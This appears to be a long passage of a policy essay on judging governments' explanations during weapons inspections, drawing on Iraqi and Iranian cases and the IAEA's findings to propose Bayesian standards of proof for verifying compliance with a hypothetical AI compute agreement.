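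The third suspicion concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, and US officials argued this publicly from September 2002. They pointed to the expensive alloy and to dimensions that seemed more precise than ordinary weapons needed. Iraq said the tubes were for the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department thought the tubes poorly suited to enrichment, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the CIA.

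UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that they had unfettered access and carried out more than 350 inspections in their first two months. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear questions, collected samples, design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed Iraqi staff. The documents showed that the dimensions were so precise because Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications while trying to improve the rockets.

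On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, also concluded that the rockets were the best explanation. Iraq was not entirely innocent, because UN sanctions barred it from importing such tubes. The ban gave it a reason for secrecy unrelated to uranium.

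### What decided each case

| Case | Explanation offered | Most useful evidence | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Tainted meat | Place and time, autopsies | 12 years to Yeltsin's statement, 14 to the published map |
| Al Hakam | Animal feed, with growth medium for hospitals | Quantities, suppliers, site design, then an insider's departure | 4 years |
| *Yinhe* | Ordinary cargo | A search of the ship | About 6 weeks |
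| Al-Shifa | Medicines | Sales records and later soil samples | No official inspection |
| Aluminium tubes | Artillery rockets | Design and purchase records, interviews | 6 months from the public accusation |

All five explanations were plausible, so plausibility did not separate the true ones from the false. The governments that lied gained time. The Soviet account survived for more than a decade, and Iraq kept Al Hakam and its equipment through four years of inspections. Both accounts included real civilian facts, such as sick sheep and working feed equipment, but these did not rule out weapons work. Al Hakam's protein production in 1993, for example, did not show what its fermenters had made in 1990.

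Outsiders made the most progress with evidence that the accused government did not control. The KGB could confiscate hospital files in Sverdlovsk but not the weather records kept in Colorado. A page could go missing from Iraq's own plans, but Iraq could not alter its supplier's records. A state that ran a secret training job would likewise have trouble changing a chip manufacturer's sales records.

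The quantities at Al Hakam were strong evidence because the real need was so small. Iraq's hospital figures were imprecise and kept changing, but a purchase 195 times the annual demand still left little room for dispute. A state can claim almost any volume of inference, so the other half of UNSCOM's method may be more useful there. UNSCOM identified a consequence of each part of Iraq's story that someone could check. For example, if hospitals had lost 17 tonnes of medium, someone should have replaced at least some of it.

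Insiders mattered less at the start than their fame suggests. Five weeks before Hussein Kamel left the country, UNSCOM's evidence had already pressured Iraq into admitting that it had made biological agents. His departure exposed that Iraq had also filled bombs and warheads with them, which the import figures could not have shown. Insiders can also support an innocent explanation. According to UNSCOM's notes of his interview, Hussein Kamel said that Iraq's nuclear work had stopped, though blueprints survived on microfiche.

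How quickly investigators got an answer depended largely on their access and on whether the suspected item still existed. Saudi officials could open every container on the *Yinhe*, and the IAEA could compare the tubes with rocket designs. At al-Shifa, the United States destroyed the best evidence for or against its accusation. Investigating a past month of computing is more like the al-Shifa case than the *Yinhe* case. The chips may be intact, but the work is over, so inspectors have to rely on whatever records remain.

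Iraq supported its two explanations with different kinds of evidence. For the growth medium, it offered recreated documents and a convenient story about riots to account for the missing files. For the tubes, it could show records of years of engineering decisions that explained the details its accusers found most suspicious. An honest organisation usually produces such records as it works, and they are hard to invent consistently afterwards.

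Even so, the true explanation did not prevent a war. American officials had several reasons for disbelieving Iraq, including its past lies. When a government lies about one site, people may not believe it when it tells the truth about another. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how Iraq's false statements in the early 1990s made it almost impossible to convince inspectors later that it had nothing left to hide. Iraq had also destroyed weapons and records in secret in 1991, so it could not prove what it had destroyed. It had even claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles instead of 83, to hide that it was making missile engines.

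These five famous cases are not a random sample. The list omits undetected deceptions and most honest explanations, which inspectors accept without press coverage, so two lies in five cases do not show that 40% of civilian explanations are false. All three mistaken or unsupported accusations came from the United States, and two of the five cases concern Iraq, where UN inspectors had unusually strong powers after a military defeat. The list is also weighted towards cases that ended in a fairly clear answer, and leaves out long inquiries such as the one into Iran's nuclear work.

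## How did the IAEA judge Iran's explanations of its nuclear work?

The International Atomic Energy Agency has been asking Iran about suspected weapons work for more than twenty years, and has never received an answer as clear as the ones about Al Hakam or the aluminium tubes. In one inquiry, which ended in 2015, the agency examined whether Iran had worked on a nuclear bomb. Another began in 2019 and concerns traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. In both, the agency had to judge explanations that it could not fully confirm or disprove.

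### From the work plan to the road map

In August 2007, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan to settle the open questions about Iran's nuclear programme. According to Paul Kerr's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the agency essentially resolved most of them, but not those about "possible military dimensions", its term for signs of weapons work. Those questions rested largely on papers, drawings and videos from member states, which the agency called the "alleged studies documentation". Iran said this material was forged. The states that supplied it did not let the agency give Iran copies of much of it, so Iran could complain that it had to answer accusations without seeing the evidence.

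An annex to the IAEA's November 2011 report set out the suspicions in 12 areas. The agency had over a thousand pages of alleged studies, information from more than ten countries and its own findings. These sources agreed on technical details, people, organisations and dates, so the agency judged the information "overall, credible". It was judging the evidence as a whole, not confirming that every document was genuine.

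Ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 achieved nothing. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers, it signed a road map with the IAEA. Under it, Iran would explain itself in writing by 15 August, meetings and visits would end by 15 October, and the agency would give its final assessment by 15 December.

### Detonators, a test chamber, calculations and purchases

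An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a core from all sides, so the detonators around it must fire almost simultaneously. The IAEA had information that in 2002 and 2003 Iran developed exploding bridgewire detonators, in which a surge of current vaporises a thin wire, and could fire several within a millionth of a second of each other. Iran said its defence ministry had wanted safer detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran supported this in 2014 with a list of five accidents. The agency found that they were unrelated to the project and did not fit its dates. In October 2015 Iran listed six more that did fit the dates, but at least one did not seem to have involved a detonator.

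Iran also said its oil and gas industry needed such detonators for cutting equipment in deep boreholes. The agency considered this "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices". But Iran said the industry identified this need only around 2007, so the need could not explain work done in 2002. The agency concluded that the detonators had "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", though it acknowledged that their civilian and conventional military use was growing. This conclusion concerns what the detonators could do and leaves open why Iran developed them.

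At the Parchin military complex, satellite images and other information indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched a chamber designed to contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Weapons designers can use such a chamber to compress a mock bomb core and measure whether the pressure is even. The design came from the publications of a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran confirmed that he had been in Iran between 1996 and 2001, but said he had worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that explosions can produce. It also said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives.

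The agency asked to visit in February 2012. Over the next three and a half years, satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and scraping the ground around it. When the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, went inside on 20 September 2015, there was no chamber. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them, and critics attacked this arrangement. The samples contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would indicate long-term storage of such chemicals. Iran disputed the satellite evidence with its own aerial photograph, so the agency obtained new images from other sources. These again indicated a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000.

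The agency concluded that the evidence "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building", but it did not conclude that Iran had tested bomb components there. The samples are weaker evidence than they seem, because cleaning that removed traces of an explosion could also have removed traces of stored chemicals.

The IAEA's most definite finding concerned computer modelling, so it is the closest precedent for a dispute about what computers were used for. Member states had reported that Iran simulated arrangements of components specific to an implosion bomb. Iran denied ever modelling a nuclear explosive. It said that published work on neutron calculations came from a researcher's doctoral studies, and showed the agency the thesis. The agency noticed that the publications shared some wording, dimensions and other parameters with the studies member states had described. Iran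 also said that its models of high explosives were for conventional weapons and that it could not discuss them.

The IAEA accepted that some of Iran's computer modelling had conventional uses, but assessed that Iran "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. The agency reached this finding by comparing documents and publications, and did not report examining any computers.

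The agency reached no verdict on Iran's purchasing. It suspected that Iran had tried to buy equipment useful for weapons development, including a high-speed camera and high-speed switches. Iran confirmed that it had asked about the camera, but said it wanted the camera for a conventional purpose and never bought one. It denied that the company in question had sought the switches. The agency wrote only that it had received no new information since 2011. It also knew that Iran had bought equipment through companies that disguised the final user, but sanctions gave Iran a reason to do this even for civilian work.

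### The verdict of December 2015

The agency concluded that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later without that coordination. None went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. Iran had denied having a coordinated weapons programme but confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved.

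On 15 December the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors adopted a resolution on the assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. The Board noted that Iran and the agency had completed the road map on schedule, and it closed its consideration of the matter without declaring Iran's answers satisfactory. Five months before the assessment, the six powers had promised in the nuclear deal to propose a resolution "with a view to closing the issue".

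### Uranium at undeclared sites

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had hidden nuclear equipment in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The IAEA could not confirm this at first, but satellite images soon showed people scraping the ground there. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 that contained particles of processed natural uranium and some particles of low-enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency access to two more sites, Varamin and Marivan, in January 2020 but allowed it that August. Inspectors found uranium particles at both.

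In its comprehensive report of May 2025, the IAEA described Iran's explanations and gave its reasons for rejecting most of them. Iran said that Turquzabad was a scrap yard that might have received old equipment from declared sites, and named a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas that had sold one such item. The agency took samples to check, and found that the particles at Turquzabad lacked key impurities common at Bandar Abbas. Iran also said it had made sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, at Varamin, but neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this.

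Iran said that the bunkers at Marivan, an explosives test site, mainly sheltered bomb-disposal teams destroying old munitions. The agency replied that teams at a large outdoor site did not need bunkers because they could stand far enough away. Iran attributed depleted uranium particles there to another country's mining in the 1960s and 1970s. The agency had no further questions about the particles, but noted that depleted uranium can also be used in neutron sources, devices that start a bomb's chain reaction.

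Iran also suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin. Inspectors had seen an unusual number of security cameras at a Turquzabad warehouse, so they asked whether the cameras had filmed anyone. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech, but photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed them there before it. On 28 May 2025 Iran presented its own intelligence investigation, which blamed a secret network of Iranians and foreigners. The evidence included official documents in Persian and printouts of two emails. The agency considered the claims unsubstantiated and did not change its assessment.

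New measurements also overturned an earlier finding in Iran's favour. In the late 1990s, scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran secretly converted an imported uranium compound into metal. Iran declared the work in 2003. In 2014 the agency re-measured the waste without opening it and judged that any missing uranium was within the margin of error. The 2015 assessment relied on that result.

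In 2022 Iran dissolved the waste and leftover metal, which allowed a much better measurement. The imported uranium contained a known share of the isotope uranium-236. If the share in the tank were a tenth lower, for example, about a tenth of the tank's uranium must have come from elsewhere. The agency found a lower share and calculated that the laboratory's waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared. The difference was far larger than the margin of error. Iran said the tank had already contained other uranium, which could explain the dilution but not the shortfall. Particles with the laboratory's isotopic signature also turned up at Turquzabad.

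### What the agency's wording means

In June 2025, Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, told the IAEA's Board that Iran had "repeatedly either not answered, or not provided technically credible answers to" the agency's questions. The May report does not define "technically credible", but the agency's reasons show how it used the term. If the scrap-yard explanation were right, certain impurities should have been present, and they were not. The job that Iran described did not require the bunkers. The agency could reject both explanations without knowing what anyone intended. An explanation could also fail because it covered only some of the evidence, and Iran had no explanation for the particles whose isotopes had been altered by processing.

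The table puts this phrase alongside others that the agency used.

| Agency's wording | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Iran "conducted" the activity | Computer modelling of a bomb | Why Iran did it, and how useful it was |
| Evidence "does not support Iran's statements" | The building at Parchin | What the building was really for |
| "Characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device" | Bridgewire detonators | Whether Iran wanted them for a bomb |
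| "Not inconsistent with" industry practice | Detonators for oil wells | Whether the explanation is true |
| Not "technically credible" | The scrap yard at Turquzabad | Where the uranium came from |
| "No longer outstanding at this stage" | Uranium particles at Marivan | Whether the agency's wider suspicions are right |

The agency used the last phrase in 2022 for a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, and in 2023 for Marivan, because it had run out of ways to investigate. It later stressed that the phrase did not mean "resolved". It still believed that Iran had processed undeclared uranium at Lavisan-Shian and tested implosion systems at Marivan.

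### The finding of non-compliance

In its May 2025 report, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran then kept material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency could not tell whether the uranium had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden elsewhere. It had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

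On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted "non-compliance with its obligations". It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Iran had a legal duty to answer the agency's questions, and failing to do so was enough for a breach, so the Board did not have to decide that Iran was building a bomb. Referring Iran to the UN Security Council would have required a second resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

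Iran's Permanent Mission replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the lack of evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. That inference is weak when inspectors cannot account for the material. Iran's procedural objections were stronger. The blog post *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025), whose writer claims long experience in IAEA safeguards, says Iran might be right that Grossi exceeded his mandate, but does not accept that Iran had been constructive.

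### Inspections since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In September 2025 it agreed with Iran on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after another critical Board resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), published that June, reported that the agency had since inspected only the Bushehr power plant. Iran had not discussed the undeclared sites with the agency during the period the report covered. The agency could not locate Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms before the first attacks.

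Little had changed by November. The agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Iran said talks about inspections could not proceed under the threat of more American attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). It also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

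At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The bombing explains why inspections stopped in 2025, but not why Iran had failed to answer questions since 2019.

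### Was it right to close the file in 2015?

Critics say the Board closed the file without full answers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* argues that Iran has still not answered the agency's questions about buildings at Parchin, and that the agency should reopen those questions. Without a full account of past work, inspectors knew less about which people, equipment and places to watch.

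Defenders of the deal thought it mattered more than full disclosure. In June 2015 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, said that his government was "not fixated on Iran specifically accounting for what they did", because it already knew what they had done. Iran's leaders had for years denied wanting a bomb and were unlikely to confess. Insisting on a confession could have prevented the deal, which cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium by about 97% and gave inspectors more access.

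Later evidence partly supports both sides. The IAEA's main finding in 2015, that the coordinated work had stopped by the end of 2003, still stood in 2025. But the agency had known much less than it needed to. In 2015 it reached no conclusion about neutron sources, and one of its indicators had weakened. In 2025 it gave the dates of two explosive tests of neutron sources in 2003. During the deal's first years, Iran also kept undeclared material or equipment from the old programme at Turquzabad.

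The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* says the present inquiry "does not re-open the military dimensions file" because it concerns whether Iran accounted for its nuclear material. The association, which favours a negotiated agreement, called the evidence that Iran had broken its obligations "clear, compelling" in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The six powers could have accepted the deal without closing the file, by leaving the remaining questions open and making some of the sanctions relief depend on progress in answering them, though Iran might have refused those terms.

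### Altered sites

Iran changed all five places before inspectors could examine them fully.

| Site | Changes | Date of changes | First access | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Demolition of all buildings | December 2003 to March 2004 | June 2004 | No uranium |
| Varamin | Demolition of most buildings | January to May 2004 | September 2020 | Processed natural uranium |
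| Parchin, suspected chamber | Refurbishment, demolition of five other structures | From February 2012 | September 2015 | No chamber, two particles of processed uranium |
| Turquzabad | Removal of containers, scraping of ground | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 | Natural and low-enriched uranium |
| Marivan | Demolition of support buildings, later of a bunker | July 2019 to January 2021 | August 2020 | Depleted uranium |

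The agency called the changes "consistent with" an effort to remove evidence and said that they had obstructed its work, but it did not treat them as proof of what had happened at each site. Their timing is suspicious, though, because the demolition at Marivan began immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad.

Clearing a site often failed to remove all the evidence. At Varamin, inspectors found uranium 16 years after the site's demolition. A data centre is much easier to clean, since staff can erase logs and saved models within hours and leave no particles behind. An AI agreement should therefore require a state to preserve its records as soon as another state raises a question, and make deleting them a violation in itself.

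Iran may also have known inspectors' questions in advance. The agency found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents. These included questions for upcoming inspections, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. A government that has the questions beforehand can prepare its answers and its sites.

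### Contested documents

Iran had some grounds for claiming that the evidence against it was forged. Much of the evidence came from governments hostile to Iran, which did not say how they had obtained it. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that supposedly showed Iranian bomb calculations. Two physicists soon pointed out that its numbers were wrong by a factor of nearly a million. VOV World's *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities* reported that Iran accused Israel in 2025 of giving the IAEA false information.

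The agency looked for details in the documents that it could check elsewhere. The alleged studies described three workshops that had made parts for a missile warhead. In 2015 Iran showed the agency videos of all three and let it visit the two that were still open, and the workshops matched the descriptions. The agency also had photographs taken on the ground at Marivan. It located the site by matching the distinctive shapes of the mountains in the photographs to satellite images, and inspectors confirmed the match when they visited.

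A forger could include real workshops and mountains, so these matches do not prove that every page is genuine. The uranium at Varamin and Marivan is stronger evidence, because the inspectors collected the samples themselves. An AI inspectorate could test a leaked file about a secret training run in the same way, by comparing its dates, chip counts and job lengths with power records that the leaker could not have seen.

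## How should an explanation be weighed when the evidence is incomplete?

As with the leaked Iran documents, the weight of any record that a state offers depends on how much more likely the record is if the state's explanation is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities a likelihood ratio. Legal scholars commonly use it to measure the relevance of evidence at trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

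Suppose 99% of honest operators and 90% of cheats could hand over a complete inference ledger. Honest operators would be only 1.1 times as likely as cheats to produce one, so the ledger hardly helps. If foreign customers would confirm their bills for 80% of honest operators and 8% of cheats, honest operators would be 10 times as likely to get confirmation. That makes confirmation much better evidence, even though fewer honest operators could get it.

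### A thousand clusters

In a hypothetical example, inspectors monitor 1,000 clusters registered for inference, 10 of which are secretly running prohibited training. Their test has the same error rates as Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, so it flags 98.9% of violators and 3.06% of honest clusters.

The test flags almost all of the 10 violators, but also about 30 of the 990 honest clusters, so only about 25% of the roughly 40 flagged clusters are violators. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the classifier's "training" labels were correct, but 62% of the runs were training. A "training" label from the same classifier is much weaker evidence when training is rare.

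Inspectors then re-run a sample of the declared work at the flagged clusters. Suppose 95% of honest clusters and 10% of violators pass this test. About 29 honest clusters and one violator pass, so passing lowers the probability of a violation to about 3%. Nine violators and one or two honest clusters fail, so failing raises it to about 85%.

These results depend heavily on how common violations are to begin with.

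| Share of all clusters violating | Probability after a flag | After a flag and a successful re-run | After a flag and a failed re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 1% | 25% | 3% | 85% |
| 10% | 78% | 27% | 98% |

Nobody knows which row would apply to an AI agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three US-Russian nuclear treaties with extensive verification. But *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) concludes from a wider set of treaties that some states sign intending to cheat. Inspectors should therefore report their results for several starting assumptions.

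### Evidence from the same source

The illustration multiplies the effect of the flag by the effect of the re-run, which is valid only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons.

Chip telemetry and a power meter often don't provide independent evidence. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power use at the wall during 49 workloads and found a correlation of about 0.9 with the power that the GPU reported. Suppose inspectors had an equally accurate classifier for each instrument, and both flagged a cluster. If they treated the flags as independent, the second flag would raise their estimate of the probability of a violation from 25% to 91%. If the meter only duplicated the telemetry, the estimate should stay at 25%.

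A second instrument adds more when it measures something the first does not. Some of the disguises in the experiment kept the computer's main processor busy, which the GPU's telemetry could not detect. The computer's components other than the GPU then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during undisguised AI and scientific work.

Results can also agree too well. If each honest re-run has a 5% chance of failing because of a technical fault, an honest state would pass 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time. A perfect score might mean that the state knew the samples in advance.

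The illustration also applies the classifier's error rates to whole clusters, although those rates come from 30-second windows on a few GPUs. A month has 86,400 such windows. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, one chip used as declared would set off about 2,600 alarms a month, so a rule that flagged a cluster after any alarm would flag every cluster.

Inspectors could wait to see whether an alarm persists. This would work very well if errors in different time windows were unrelated, but an unusual kind of inference may look like training all month. Accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% whether the windows lasted 15 seconds or two minutes, which suggests that some errors persist. Inspectors would need to measure error rates at whole facilities doing known work.

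### When is a probability high enough to act?

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *A* the cost of acting against an honest state and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If missing a violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation, inspectors should pursue a flagged cluster when the probability of a violation is above 10%. They should therefore pursue one at 25%, and stop once a successful re-run has lowered the probability to 3%.

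Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives a judge's threshold for guilt in a similar way, by minimising the expected harm to justice. Criminal courts usually treat a false conviction as worse than a false acquittal. Laudan (2010), in *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, interprets their standard of proof as roughly 95% confidence. Under the formula, a 95% threshold implies that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

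An inspectorate can choose from many responses, each with its own threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then investigating the site more intensively, then letting people examine records that only software would normally read. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the inquiry. An honest state can answer a question with little trouble, so a 1% probability of a violation might justify asking one, while a military strike should require near certainty.

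The formula gives drastic results when one error is far worse than the other. If missing a violation were 1,000 times as bad as wrongly switching off a cluster, the threshold would be about 0.1%. Every cluster in the illustration starts at 1%, so inspectors would switch off all 1,000 before testing any. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction might accept this. Others would reply that one prohibited run is unlikely to lead to extinction, and the two sides could disagree by several orders of magnitude about how bad a missed violation is.

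False accusations also do lasting damage. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using "yellow rain", an alleged chemical or biological weapon, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many of these allies concluded that America "could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight", which made later accusations, including true ones, harder to act on.

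Many legal theorists object to deciding guilt by any probability threshold, partly because a high probability may come entirely from group statistics. If 90% of a country's clusters were being used to cheat, each one would be 90% likely to be used that way, even with no evidence about that cluster itself. Inspectors could use such statistics to choose which sites to visit, but a finding against a state should rest on evidence about the cluster in question.

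Even a correct finding may not deter anyone. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) considered a violator who accepts the risk of detection because the gains outweigh the likely consequences. In "After Detection—What?" (1961), he wrote that a violator may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

A plausible explanation can easily discourage a reaction, because it only has to give reluctant governments a reason to wait. If inspectors detect 90% of violations but governments act on a third of those, a cheat has only a 30% chance of facing any consequences. Those consequences must also do more than restore the earlier situation. Otherwise, the cheat can view the bet as Iklé described it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". For example, a state that only has to delete a prohibited model when caught is hardly worse off for having tried.

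### Who has to prove what?

Work on AI verification contains little about standards of proof. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes dispute resolution and penalties from its scope, and Scher and Thiergart exclude responses to violations. The MIRI draft agreement sets no standard of proof for finding a violation, and the burden of proof varies between its articles. Operators must switch off their chips unless verification gives "sufficient assurance", which puts the burden on the accused. A state needs "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" to use force, which puts the burden on the accuser. When one state raises a concern, the other must provide clarification, so the burden shifts during the dispute.

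The illustration shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a finding against a state requires a failed re-run, and an accuser with the burden of proof cannot demand one.

| Burden of proof | Clusters that must undergo a re-run | Violators that fail | Honest clusters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accuser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the accused, from the start | 1,000 | 9 | About 50 |
| On the accused, after a flag | 40 | 9 | 1 or 2 |

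Shifting the burden of proof to the state after telemetry flags a cluster works best here. It catches as many violators as testing everyone does, with far fewer re-runs and false findings. But a state that can fool the telemetry never has to explain anything, so inspectors should also re-run work at some randomly chosen unflagged clusters.

The accuser should have to show the anomaly before the accused has to explain it. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a dispute in which the United States was reluctant to do this. The Soviet Union had been encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, and the United States complained that this hindered verification. The Soviets reportedly asked which data the Americans needed. The Americans did not want to answer, because a list would have revealed how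 they collected intelligence and what they could not detect. Readings from the inspectorate's own instruments would avoid this problem, since both sides would know what the instruments measure.

Someone also has to decide whether the state has met its burden. Scher and colleagues' draft gives this decision to the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Either could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own sites, and apparently a finding against itself. Excluding the accused state from the vote would leave its main rival as the only judge. An independent panel could instead establish the facts and leave penalties to the council. The draft's presumption about a state's aim applies only after someone has shown that the run took place, so it can't help establish that fact.

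### When a state refuses to explain

SIPRI lists several possible motives for the Soviet encryption. Moscow may have wanted to protect military secrets, respond to what it saw as American violations, or press the United States to ratify the SALT II arms treaty. It may also have been hiding a prohibited missile, though SIPRI thought encryption would have been a clumsy way to do that because it was so easy to notice.

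A state might refuse to explain its AI compute because it is hiding a violation, or because it is protecting military or commercial secrets. Suppose that 60% of violators would refuse, and that 40% of honest states with a flagged cluster would too. If the probability of a violation was 25% before the refusal, it would rise only to 33%.

The agreement can make refusal more informative by making it easy and safe to explain. If states could choose a check that reveals only whether prohibited training took place, perhaps only 2% of honest states would still refuse. If 60% of violators still refused, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation to 91%. Violators would probably switch to false explanations, but inspectors can at least test those.

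Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a state that won't cooperate. Inspectors could presume that it committed the suspected violation, or the agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation. The second is fairer when honest states have secrets to protect. Inspectors can usually be sure that a state has refused, and would not have to claim to know what its chips did.

### Explained, refuted or unresolved

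If the only possible findings were "violation" and "no violation", most doubtful cases would fall into the same category. Laudan makes this criticism of criminal courts. If conviction requires 95% confidence, an acquittal may mean that the jury thought the defendant innocent or that it was 94% sure of guilt. Andrew Leipold proposed letting juries declare a defendant innocent if innocence is more likely than guilt, but Laudan thinks this standard is too weak to clear anyone's name.

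An AI inspectorate could use three findings about an explanation.

| Finding | What inspectors must have established | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | The account passed tests that a false one would probably fail, and the remaining compute is too small for a violation | Inspectors close the question and publish their reasons |
| Refuted | An important part of the account is false | The state must correct it, and inspectors investigate what the chips really did |
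| Unresolved | Neither of these | Inspectors list the missing evidence, increase monitoring and set a date for review |

A "refuted" explanation does not mean that the state trained a prohibited model, because a government may lie to protect a lawful secret or may be wrong about the facts. SIPRI gives the example of biological toxins that CIA researchers kept after President Nixon ordered their destruction. An American declaration that the toxins were gone would have been false, even if the officials who wrote it believed it.

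If the parties agreed to accept a risk below 5%, the flagged clusters that passed the re-run could count as explained. A single failed re-run should leave the matter unresolved, because the cause may be a technical fault. If an equally reliable second check, using different equipment and software, also failed, the probability of a violation would rise from 85% to 99%.

A state that is cheating may be satisfied with an unresolved finding, and a rival may want to use one to keep an honest state under suspicion indefinitely. Naming the missing evidence makes the finding harder to abuse in either way, because everyone can see what would change it. The IAEA's phrase "no longer outstanding at this stage" did not indicate what would change the finding.

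Repeated unresolved findings deserve more attention than a single one. If a state has five findings, each with a 25% probability of being a violation, the chance that at least one is a violation is 76% if they are unrelated. If all five came from clusters running the same unusual program, that chance might still be only about 25%. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot build up a large violation from many ambiguous ones. Inspectors should first check whether the findings have a common cause, since penalizing each one could punish an honest state five times for the same program.
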